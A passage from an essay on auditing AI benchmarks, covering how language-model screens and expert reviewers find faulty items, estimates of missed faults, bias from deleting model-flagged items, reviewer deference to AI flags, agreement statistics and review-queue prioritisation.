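Restoring real faults that someone has since corrected makes the test more realistic. Tu and colleagues' comparison with the expert revisions of BIXBench works this way, and Zhai and colleagues' 1,170 revised items from Humanity's Last Exam could be used the same way. A team's private record of faults it has fixed is safer to use than published corrections, which models may have trained on.

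To test a grader, the team can plant errors in responses instead of items, as with Xiao and Cai's reversed budget judgements. The team could write a correct response, change one required detail at a time, and check whether the grader takes marks off, which can expose lenient grading. Writing the same correct answer in several formats tests whether the grader is too strict.

### Comparing two screens

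The overlap between two screens also gives an estimate of how many faults both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second.

Suppose experts confirm 60 faults from screen A and 50 from screen B, and 40 of these are the same. The screens have found 70 different faults between them. Screen B caught 40 of the 60 faults that A found, or two-thirds. If B catches two-thirds of all faults, its 50 must be two-thirds of the total, so the total is 75 and five faults remain unseen. In general, if the screens find $n_A$ and $n_B$ faults and share $m$ of them, the estimated total is

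$$\hat N=\frac{n_A n_B}{m}=\frac{60\times50}{40}=75.$$

The numbers must refer to confirmed faults. Two models may raise the same false positives, and counting those would distort the overlap.

The method assumes that B is as likely to catch a fault that A missed as one that A found. This is rarely true of two language models, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the benchmark has 25 more faults that neither screen can detect. The screens would still find 60 and 50 faults, with 40 in common, so the estimate would still be 75. But the real total would be 100, and both screens would have missed 30 faults instead of five.

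In the survey-question study, the two models agreed with each other on 83% of decisions but with the experts on only 69%, and a gap remained after correcting for chance agreement. The estimate from two similar models is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Running one model twice is even less informative. In the cardiology study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. But the list of known errors included only errors the system had flagged at least once, so these figures leave out any error it misses every time.

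Very different screens can instead make the estimate too high. If one checks the wording and the other looks for unusual patterns in models' answers, the first will mostly find unclear questions and the second mostly wrong keys. They may then have only ten faults in common, and the formula would give a total of 300. Making a separate estimate for each type of fault reduces this error, provided both screens can detect that type.

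Models and experts may be a better pair, since each can notice things the other overlooks. On the 50 BIXBench tasks, the experts found 24 issues. The models matched 20 of these exactly and raised five other strong candidates. If all five are real, the models found 25 issues, and the estimated total is $24\times25/20=30$. The two groups found 29 between them, so only one would remain unfound. That is probably too low, because the experts' revisions did not change the evaluation scripts, and the calculation leaves out the models' warnings about scoring, some of which may be right.

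## Does screening by models make a benchmark easier for models?

A model that screens a benchmark may flag a valid question because it gets the answer wrong itself. If the models later tested on the benchmark would make the same mistake, deleting the question raises their scores without fixing any error in the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sound items, a tested model answers 800 of them correctly, and a screen wrongly flags 100. If the screen's mistakes have nothing to do with the tested model's, the tested model fails about 20 of those 100, and deleting them leaves its score at 80%. But if it fails 60 of them, it now has 760 right out of 900, or 84.4%. In general, deletion raises the score by

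$$d\,(a_u-a_f),$$

where $d$ is the share of items deleted, $a_f$ is the model's accuracy on the flagged items and $a_u$ is its accuracy on the rest. Here that is 0.1 × (84.4 − 40), or 4.4 points.

### Do models share mistakes?

The argument holds only if models fail on the same items, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to MMLU questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more, even when from different companies. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports agreement of 64–74% for questions about images, compared with 26–27% after shuffling the answers between questions.

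These figures probably overstate the problem, because any answer that differs from the answer key is counted as a mistake. If the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as sharing a mistake. Strong models miss few sound questions, so a larger share of their apparent errors comes from wrong keys. This could also explain part of the rise with accuracy. A better test needs a reference that doesn't depend on the key, such as the judgements of many people.

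### Tang and Qu's test on minimal pairs

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) ran such a test on grammar benchmarks. Each item is a minimal pair, meaning two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The benchmark labels one sentence acceptable, and a model gets the item right if it assigns that sentence the higher probability.

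The label can be wrong. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, generated 67,000 English pairs from templates, and templates sometimes produce a contrast that native speakers don't hear. Tang and Qu found three public datasets that include each person's judgement:

- In BLiMP, about 20 crowd workers judged each of 348 English pairs by choosing the more natural sentence.
- For Quebec French, Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, took pairs from an official language guide and had twelve native speakers judge each one. Tang and Qu used 1,693 of these pairs.
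- For Dutch, Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025), in *BLiMP-NL*, had native speakers rate single sentences on a seven-point scale. Tang and Qu used 756 pairs.

They started with English and Quebec French. They counted a label as rejected if half or fewer of the judges chose the sentence it marks as acceptable. By this rule, the judges rejected the labels of 19 English pairs and 112 French ones.

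Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna then each screened every pair in two ways. In the forced-choice version, the model picked the better sentence without seeing the label, and a pair was flagged if the model's choice differed from the label. In the rating version, the model scored each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and a pair was flagged unless the intended sentence scored higher. Tang and Qu also tried a majority vote of the three forced-choice screens, for a total of seven screens. For comparison, they drew small panels from the human judges and scored both the panels and the screens against the remaining judges. The table gives the English results.

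| Who checked | Agreement with the remaining judges | Recall of rejected labels | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| One model, forced choice | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% | 21–36% |
| One model, rating | 81.2–90.1% | 38–52% | 9–19% |
| Three models voting | 94.9% | 11% | 29% |

The forced-choice screens agreed with the human majority more often than five people did, but they found far fewer of the rejected labels than one person did. High agreement means little here because people accept the label in roughly 95% of pairs. The English recall figures are rough because they are based on only 19 rejected labels. The forced-choice screens did better on the French pairs, where their recall was 38–46%, compared with 50% for one person.

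### Sound pairs that models flag

Tang and Qu next tested ten open models on the pairs. Their main filter, chosen in advance, was Gemini's rating screen, which had the best F1 on the English pairs. Among pairs whose label people supported, the ten models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs this screen flagged than on the others. The gaps for the other six screens ranged from 18.2 to 32.1 points, and every tested model was less accurate on the flagged pairs, whichever screen was used.

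In one French pair, the choice is whether a painter makes good use of "matériaux" or "médiums" such as oil, acrylic and watercolour. Eleven of the twelve native speakers chose the intended word, "matériaux", but eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums". All seven screens flagged the pair. Deleting it would hide a real difference between the models and the speakers.

Deleting every pair the main filter flagged raised accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. The next table shows the ten models' average score for each language.

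| | All pairs | Without the labels people rejected | Without the pairs the main filter flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 78.1% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Quebec French | 81.9% | 84.4% | 87.8% |

The French row shows the bias most clearly. The filter removed 426 pairs, including 341 whose labels people had supported, and kept 27 of the 112 pairs whose labels people had rejected. If people had first removed all 112 rejected pairs, 1,581 would have remained. Deleting the 341 supported pairs would still have raised the average score by about 4 points, because they make up 22% of the remaining pairs and the models scored 19.1 points lower on them than on the rest.

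At most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the rankings, so the benchmark would still be nearly as useful for choosing between models. But it would make models look closer to native speakers than they are.

### Hard for models or hard for everyone?

Some sentences are difficult for any reader, so people might also flag hard pairs. Tang and Qu checked this by having human judges flag pairs. The sound pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the tested models than the rest, and the gap rose to 21.7 points for those flagged by a majority of three people. In the same comparison, the main filter's gap was 19.5 points. A single human screener would therefore probably produce most of the headline gap too, and the main filter's flags look no more biased than those of three people.

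The forced-choice screens give better evidence of a bias specific to models. These screens and the three-model vote flagged about as many sound pairs as three people did, but the sound pairs they flagged were 5.8 to 10.5 points harder than those the people flagged. Three of the four differences were statistically clear.

Tang and Qu later added a prompt, closer to the screens of the first view, that showed the model the label and asked whether most native speakers would agree. With this prompt, the gap was 14.2 to 18.9 points, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from the gap for one person. Screening against a given label may therefore be less biased than asking a model for its own preference, although they didn't plan this analysis in advance.

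For the Dutch pairs, they fixed the prompts, the filter and the criteria for success before seeing any output. Sound pairs that the main filter flagged were 13.4 points harder, and deleting every pair it flagged raised scores by 1.6 points more than random deletion did. Sound pairs that a single rater flagged were 8.5 points harder, and the further 5 points for the main filter could be chance. The average score on the Dutch benchmark was also almost the same whether pairs were removed using the filter or the human ratings. The replication confirms that models tend to flag sound items that are hard, but it adds little evidence that they do so more than people.

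### How far the result carries

The ten tested models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not be the same for the strongest models. A stronger model fails fewer sound items, so biased deletion can hide fewer of its failures, but those failures may overlap more with the screener's. Using a much stronger screener does not fully solve the problem, since the gap appeared even though the three screening models were presumably far more capable than the tested ones.

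Grammar is also unusual because the correct answer is whatever native speakers accept, and they differ. Beauchemin and colleagues found that individual judges agreed with the majority 96% of the time on the verb endings *-é* and *-er*, but only 70% of the time on sentences with an "orphan preposition". In mathematics, by contrast, a screener can work out the answer and an expert can check the proof. Tang and Qu's prompts also told the models to go with their first impression and give no explanation, whereas the screens in MisleadQA and HEART-Bench required reasons. So the bias is probably smaller when factual questions are checked against criteria, but nobody has run the same experiment there.

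The experiment also deleted every flagged pair without review, and some benchmark builders do the same. *RFEval* (2026), which tests whether models' stated reasoning is faithful, used an automatic model check that removed 1,313 of 8,499 items, including 482 of the 1,343 programming items. Many of those removals may have been right, but the counts can't show whether the check also removed items that models find hard.

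Checking only the items that a filter keeps won't reveal whether filtering made the benchmark easier for models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that two people reviewed samples of 50 items from a dataset. Each accepted at least 88% of the items that the model filter had kept, and the filter was generally stricter than the people. This is good evidence that the remaining items are sound, but it can't show whether the sound items that the filter removed were harder for models than the ones it kept.

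### What expert review can correct

If experts make the final decision on every flagged item, they can restore the sound ones. In the Quebec French case, restoring nine in ten of the 341 sound pairs would cut the bias from about 4 points to about 0.4. These restorations are the main reason to expect a smaller effect under the first view than in Tang and Qu's experiment. The reduction depends on experts judging each item themselves, because an expert who accepts the model's reasoning will delete the same items the model would have.

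Expert review can't correct faults that the screen doesn't flag, and those faults may also favour models. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 items has 30 wrong keys where models give the right answer, and 10 wrong keys that match a misconception the models share. A screen for disagreement with the key will flag the 30 and miss the 10. Correcting the 30 raises the models' scores by 3 percentage points. Correcting the other 10 would lower them by 1 point, but the experts never see those items. The cleaned benchmark therefore scores the models 1 point too high, even though every expert verdict was right.

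Some wrong answer keys reward strong models. Among the mislabelled examples in older datasets, Northcutt and colleagues found that more powerful classifiers matched the original, wrong labels more often than simpler ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

To find such faults, experts have to look at items on which models and the key agree. The random sample of unflagged items described in the previous section includes such items. *BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 380 multiple-choice questions in bioengineering, instead audited the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and another 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly.

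### Telling repair from bias

Scores rose after experts revised Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, as they should after a successful repair. Removing hard but sound items also raises scores, so the rise alone can't show which happened.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, shows that the items models get wrong can be a mix of mislabelled items and hard ones. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, which two separate groups have relabelled. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the set. About 61% of the images that all of them got wrong had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole set. Deleting these images would remove more than a thousand wrong labels, but also several hundred correctly labelled images that were too hard for every classifier. Four checks help to separate the two effects.

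Deleting random items leaves models' expected scores unchanged, so if scores rise more after screening than after random deletion, the difference comes from which items the screen chose. But faulty items are hard for models too, so this difference combines the effect of removing faulty items with the effect of bias towards items that models can answer. The comparison is more useful if it covers only the flagged items that experts have judged sound, and if it includes a set of items that people flagged.

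Comparing the questions a filter keeps with others of similar difficulty also helps in judging the filter's effect. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, examined the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro after a filter based on models' answers and a later review. Among 1,191 pairs of models unrelated to the filter, 113 changed order on the kept questions, compared with 6 to 19 on random subsets of MMLU and 46 to 63 on subsets with similar subjects, difficulty and answer letters. Using only random subsets for comparison would therefore have made the filter look much more disruptive.

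Correcting a flagged item's answer key instead of deleting the item keeps hard questions in the benchmark, but the results still depend on the scoring rule. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, about half of them from ImageNet. Guo rescored that half under two rules. When the scoring accepted the newly found labels as well as the old ones, the best classifier's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. This rule can't lower a score, because it adds credit for right answers and never removes credit for wrong ones. When the scoring accepted only the objects that people had found in the image, the same classifier's score rose by one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, on the images that still had a valid answer.

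Models should not make the final decision on the new answer keys either. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, weaker models' scores were too high because the key contained some of the same mistakes. The inflation was often largest for models from the same company as the model that supplied the key.

A model that deletes every item where its answer differs from the key will score 100% on the rest. MisleadQA avoided this problem by screening with models that were not in its test panel. But the strongest model is usually both the best screener and the one people most want to test. A team can still screen with that model if it reports the model's score separately.

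This direct advantage depends on how many models vote. Li measured the reverse effect on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, using filters that keep tasks few models can solve. A model lost about 4.1 points when it was one of eight voters and 0.4 when it was one of 96. When half of an eight-model panel came from one family, models in that family that hadn't voted lost about 0.7 points. By the same logic, a filter that deletes what models get wrong should help the voters and other models in their families, though Li didn't measure that case.

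Choosing a screener from another company won't remove the shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 open models, using simple classifiers that read a true-or-false verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated between families than within them (0.26 against 0.36). Yet two models from different families both accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for two from the same family. With another type of classifier, this rate was slightly higher across families than within them. Each model's error rate mattered more than which company had made it.

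If a team publishes the items it removed, other researchers can test new models on them and have their own experts review them. If models do badly on removed items that experts consider sound, part of the rise in scores came from removing those items. *From Small to Large* similarly releases a list of the 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models missed, and describes them as needing review, not as confirmed errors. *BioEVAL* keeps the questions that its reviewers sent back for revision, so that experts can fix them for a later release. A team that has to keep its questions private can still publish each model's score on the removed items and how many of those items experts judged sound.

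## How should expert review be organised?

Expert review is worthwhile only if the experts judge the items for themselves. How far they do so depends partly on what they see, who they are and how much time they have.

### Showing the model's reason or hiding it

The case for showing reviewers the model's reason is that it saves time. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's labels for the emotions in short texts, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, which took about 50% longer. If a flag takes ten minutes to check with the reason and fifteen without it, reviewing 1,420 flags takes 355 hours instead of 237.

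Showing reviewers a model's suggestions doesn't always save time. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers sort quotes from community meetings into themes. On the main set of quotes, workers took 54 seconds per quote on their own and between 66 and 91 seconds with a model's suggestions, although part of the extra time was spent rating the suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident. When Schroeder and colleagues used these workers' labels as the reference answers, the models' measured accuracy went up. The same could happen with a benchmark if experts see a model's proposed answers while correcting the answer key.

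Reviewers can instead record their own verdict before seeing the flag. OpenAI's engineers worked this way on SWE-Bench Pro, and the physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench usually saw neither of the competing labels.

### The AI scribe study

An audit from August 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a review in which the experts agree with nearly everything. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the clinical note. Models proposed possible errors, a panel of two other models tried to refute each one, and a third model decided when the two disagreed. Of the 5,898 candidates that reached the panel, 618 survived.

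Two clinicians then judged separate samples. Each sample mixed findings the panel had upheld with candidates it had rejected, and the clinicians didn't know which were which.

| | Upheld by the panel | Clinician agreed | Refused by the panel | Clinician called it a real error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Physician author | 21 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 32 | 13 | 13 |

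The clinicians endorsed 32 of the 33 candidates that the panel had kept, but they also endorsed all 13 that it had thrown out, so they rejected only one item in 46. The first figure alone would suggest excellent precision, but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from these results whether nearly all the flags are real or the clinicians accept whatever they are asked to check.

A more charitable explanation is that the clinicians may have had a lower standard for calling something an error than the panel, which was instructed to refute a candidate whenever that was defensible. Fox and colleagues tested how much the standard matters by giving one model the same 1,295 candidates under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to refute where it could, and 79.0% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A clinician using the second standard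 would endorse most of the refused candidates without deferring to anyone.

The 13 refused candidates can't settle the matter because nobody had established that they were wrong. The panel had also rated them important. The study needed some items known to be sound.

As the experiment with the two instructions showed, a benchmark team that asks its experts "Is anything wrong with this item?" will get a very different count from one that asks "Could a correct answer lose the mark?" The team should therefore write down the standard before the review starts and publish it with the results.

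### Experiments on people who see AI verdicts

Experiments in which researchers plant wrong advice give clearer evidence of deference. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and 12 of the AI's suggested ratings were deliberately wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8%. The very experienced readers were less affected, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

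Explanations don't reliably protect people from bad AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. A reviewer can check a benchmark flag such as "the question refers to a table that isn't there" at a glance, so hiding the reason gains little. But if the flag is "the correct answer is 14, not 12", a reviewer who reads the model's derivation may repeat any mistake in it.

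Asking reviewers for a judgement before showing them the AI's seems to reduce deference. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts immediately. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's verdicts.

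| | AI shown at once | Own judgement first |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

*Only for findings on which radiologists were expected to agree most.

The differences were modest and the groups were small. Judging first took no more time on average, though Fogliato and colleagues had expected it to take longer. The effect of seeing the AI first came almost entirely from findings that weren't critical to the animal's health, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over the critical ones.

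Judging first also has a drawback, because people become attached to their initial judgement. The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were in this study, so they rejected a good deal of useful advice. A benchmark reviewer who has just called an item sound may likewise dismiss a correct flag. If the reviewer's verdict still conflicts with the flag after they have seen the reason for it, it makes sense to pass the item to a second person.

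In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts also made an estimate before seeing the AI's. They then switched from wrong to right in 29 of 560 assessments and from right to wrong in 38, or about 7%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the much larger drop in the mammogram study, because the 560 assessments include those where the AI's advice was right.

The review form should ask for a verdict first and leave the repair as a separate task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and its overall accuracy was about the same as the other group's. A benchmark form that asks for a replacement answer as soon as someone ticks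 "faulty" also discourages rejection, since ticking "keep" is less work.

Beck and colleagues also found that people caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics, which is a reason not to recruit reviewers only from the team that built the screen.

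### Measuring deference with known sound items

A team can measure how much its reviewers defer to the model's flags by mixing sound items into the queue without marking them as tests. At least two experts should already have approved each of these items without seeing any flag. A model then writes a plausible but false reason for flagging each item, and the team gives the items to reviewers who haven't seen them before.

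Some reviewers will reject sound items even without a flag, so reviewers should see half of the sound items unflagged. If they call 20% of the falsely flagged items faulty and 5% of the unflagged sound items, the flags account for the difference of 15 percentage points.

The result also helps to correct the measured precision. Suppose reviewers uphold a share $q$ of the real flags, a share $s$ of the false flags on sound items, and a share $h$ of correct flags on items with planted faults. If $p$ is the true precision of the screen, then

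$$q = hp + s(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-s}{h-s}.$$

With $q=60\%$, $h=90\%$ and $s=20\%$, the true precision is about 57%, close to what the reviewers reported. If they accept half of the false flags instead, the same 60% implies a true precision of only 25%. And if they accept everything, as the clinicians in the scribe study nearly did, all three shares are 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so the review gives no information about the screen. (The estimate also assumes that the planted flags are about as persuasive as the real ones.)

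Reviewers should know that the queue contains some false flags, but not which ones. Telling them is fairer and probably makes them more careful. Reviewing forty sound items and forty planted faults at ten minutes each takes a little over 13 hours.

This test misses a second kind of deference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people who use automated systems act on incorrect advice and also overlook problems that the system fails to flag. A reviewer might confirm a flag about badly ordered options and never notice that the answer key is wrong. To test for this, the team can flag a few of the planted items for something trivial and see whether reviewers find the serious fault.

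The audit of *BioEVAL*'s 20 hardest and 20 easiest questions for models used a simpler version of the mixed queue. The organisers shuffled the two groups together, so reviewers couldn't tell why a question was there. Experts from 17 research groups advised revising or removing 16 of the hard questions and 5 of the easy ones. They were clearly not accepting or rejecting everything. Nobody had confirmed beforehand that the easy questions were sound, though, so the five may be real faults, excessive strictness or a mixture. (The complaints about the hard questions were often about unclear superlatives, such as "least important", or more than one defensible answer.)

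### Matching reviewers to items

Specialists know more, and they may also defer less to a model on tasks in their own field. Of the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks. But the mammogram study found automation bias in experts doing a familiar task, so expertise doesn't always prevent it.

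Items should be matched to reviewers by topic rather than by department, because a laser physicist may be no better than a chemist at judging a question about neutron stars. Tagging each item with a narrow subject before assigning it helps, and so does an "outside my field" button that returns the item to the queue. Without that button, reviewers have to guess, or mark items uncertain because no suitable expert is available, as happened in several subjects of HLE-Verified.

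An item's author is often the quickest source of missing information, such as the edition of a guideline or an assumption left out of the question. But authors have a stake in the answer, so the team can send them the specific objection and ask for evidence or a proposed repair, while leaving the decision to someone else. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the author and two independent clinicians rated 50 AI responses without seeing the model judges' verdicts. Because the author had agreed closely with one of the clinicians, the paper treats the three-way majority as secondary and relies mainly on the two independent ratings. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, and that gap might have shrunk if the clinician had seen their verdicts.

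### One reviewer, two or three

A single expert is often unreliable on the cases that a screen flags. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in medical notes were genuine. Their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement.

We can calculate how much a second reviewer helps in the earlier example, where the screen flags 480 faulty items and 940 sound ones. Suppose each expert wrongly dismisses 10% of the faulty items and wrongly judges 5% of the sound ones to be faulty, that experts' errors are independent, and that each expert takes ten minutes to read an item.

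| Rule | Readings | Hours | Real faults dismissed | Sound items changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 1,420 | 237 | 48 | 47 |
| A second reads only the items the first would change | 1,987 | 331 | 52 | 5 |
| Two read every flag | 3,016 | 503 | 13 | 7 |

In the last two rows, a third expert settles disagreements. The middle rule takes 95 more hours than a single reviewer and prevents nearly all the harmful changes to sound items, but it does not recover the faults that the first reviewer dismissed. Having two people read every flag takes 266 extra hours and prevents about 75 errors, or one for every three and a half hours. Reading the unflagged items would take about 12 hours per fault, because only 1.4% of those items are faulty. Adding a second reader for the flags is therefore a better use of time than reading the unflagged items.

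Experts who trained on the same textbooks will make some of the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller than the table suggests. It is smaller still if the second reviewer can see the first one's verdict. The third reviewer should also judge the item before reading the other two opinions. If three reviewers can't settle the question, marking the item uncertain and recording what evidence would resolve it is more useful than adding a fourth vote.

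### When agreement figures mislead

Teams often report how well their reviewers agree, but the usual coefficients can be badly misleading when nearly all the items are sound. Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 unflagged items.

| | Second reviewer: sound | Second reviewer: faulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| First reviewer: sound | 92 | 3 |
| First reviewer: faulty | 3 | 2 |

They agree on 94 of the 100. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

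$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.94. Each reviewer calls 95% of the items sound, so chance agreement is $p_e=0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$, and kappa is only 0.37. If each had called half the items faulty and they had still disagreed on six, kappa would have been 0.88. If both had called every item sound, they would have agreed perfectly, but kappa would have been undefined.

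Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed for lopsided data, estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average share of items that the reviewers call faulty. In this example the estimate is 0.095, so AC1 is 0.93. This suggests excellent agreement, whereas the other coefficient suggests poor agreement for the same 100 pairs of verdicts.

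The two models in the scribe study show a milder version of the same effect. They agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, but both rejected most of them, and kappa was 0.44. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, which is better than choosing one, but publishing the four counts is better still. The counts in the table above show that when one reviewer called an item faulty, the other agreed in only two cases out of five. That figure matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a single reviewer's objection.

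None of these figures measures accuracy. In the X-ray study, the radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts before making their own agreed with one another more, probably because they all relied on the same source. Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only when the reviewers judged separately.

### Where the hours go

At ten minutes an item, reading all 10,000 items in the example once would take about 1,667 hours. Reading the 1,420 flagged items would take 237 hours and a random sample of 300 unflagged items another 50, for a total of 287 hours, or 17% of the time needed to read everything. The sample would contain about four faulty items, enough to estimate the number of faulty items that were not flagged, but with a wide margin of error, as the earlier calculations showed.

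The ten-minute figure was chosen for convenience. It is more than enough for a trivia question and far too little for a research problem. If experts have to solve each item and that takes an hour, the same plan needs 1,720 hours. A short trial with 20 or 30 flagged items will show which figure is closer before the team hires anyone.

The size of the queue also depends heavily on how the team combines its screens. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had models select papers for literature reviews. When they required three models to agree, they selected 43 papers from one set of 445. They would have selected 228 if they had accepted any paper chosen by either of two models, mainly because one of those two treated almost any mention of industry as relevant.

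If reviewers don't have time to check every flagged item, they should start with the items likely to yield the most faults per hour. An item that has a chance $p$ of being faulty and takes $t$ minutes to check yields $60p/t$ faults per hour on average. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Queue | Chance of a fault | Minutes per item | Faults per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both models flag the item | 70% | 10 | 4.2 |
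| One model objects to the wording | 20% | 5 | 2.4 |
| One model disputes the key | 30% | 30 | 0.6 |
| No flag | 1.4% | 10 | 0.08 |

By this measure, disputed keys come third because they take long to check. But a wrong key does more damage than an awkward sentence, and if the team counts it as five times as bad, the disputed keys score 3.0 and move ahead of the second queue. Without such weights, reviewers would spend their time on quick, minor faults and never reach the hard problems.

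Items on which the screens disagree should go to experts early, even though a flag is more likely to be right when both models raise it. If experts read 50 items that only model A flagged and 50 that only model B flagged, they will soon know which model's lone flags are worth checking, and the team can reorder the rest of the queue. Such items can also be more error-prone than the rest, as in the cardiology study. Mäntylä and colleagues similarly advise spending human effort on borderline cases. In their six reviews, people were wrong in 5 of the 108 disagreements with models, so the experts' judgments in such disagreements also need occasional checking.

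A ranked queue makes it harder to measure how well the screen works, because experts read the most suspicious items first. Setting aside a tenth of the flags and reviewing them in random order solves this. Random samples are also useful for checking the reviewers' own work. In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave every problem in their olympiad benchmark at least one independent audit and rechecked a random 5% each week. They used the findings to update the guidelines and retrain annotators.

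### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, tested a way of ordering this kind of work on images. A classifier estimates the probability of each possible label, and each image gets a priority score:

$$\text{priority}=\underbrace{-\ln p(\text{current label})}_{\text{how wrong the label looks}}-\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c\Big)}_{\text{how ambiguous the image looks}}$$

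(This is the form for an image that has one label so far.) Suppose two images are both labelled "cat", and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 2% for each. For the first image, it gives "dog" 96% and "fox" 2%. For the second, it gives "dog" and "fox" 49% each. Both labels look equally wrong, but the first image scores 3.7 and the second 3.1. Annotators review the higher-scoring image first because they will probably agree on it quickly, whereas the other may need many opinions.

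Annotators then label the top image one after another until one label has more votes than any other. The process then moves to the next image, and the classifier can learn from the corrections along the way.

Bernhardt and colleagues simulated the annotators. For everyday photographs, they drew each new label at random from about 51 that real people had given the same image, so the mistakes were realistic. They also used chest X-rays that radiologists had relabelled. Reviewing images in ranked order corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as picking them at random. Even with a basic classifier, reaching 90% correct labels took two and a half to three times fewer annotations.

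They also ran the method on an evaluation set, which is closer to a benchmark. About 40% of its labels were wrong, and the method selected a tenth of the images for relabelling. Of the selected images, 87% or 97.5% were mislabelled, depending on how the errors had arisen.

| Labels used for scoring | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| True labels | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| 40% wrong | 45.9% | 46.5% |
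| After relabelling 10% of images | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| After relabelling 20% of images | 55.9% | 55.3% |

The wrong labels made the worse model score higher. Relabelling a tenth of the images made the two models' scores equal, and relabelling a fifth made the better model score higher, but by much less than its true lead.

The gains would probably be smaller for benchmarks than in this test. Few benchmarks have close to 40% wrong answer keys, so a smaller share of reviews would find a real error. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that errors that follow a consistent pattern can stay hidden because the classifier may learn the pattern. They also advise against evaluating the model that did the ranking.

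The bigger difference is that an ambiguous question is itself a fault, whereas an ambiguous photograph just takes more work to label and can reasonably be left until later. A benchmark team could use the priority score for suspected wrong answer keys and keep a separate queue for questions that seem to have two readings.

### Records, versions and rescoring

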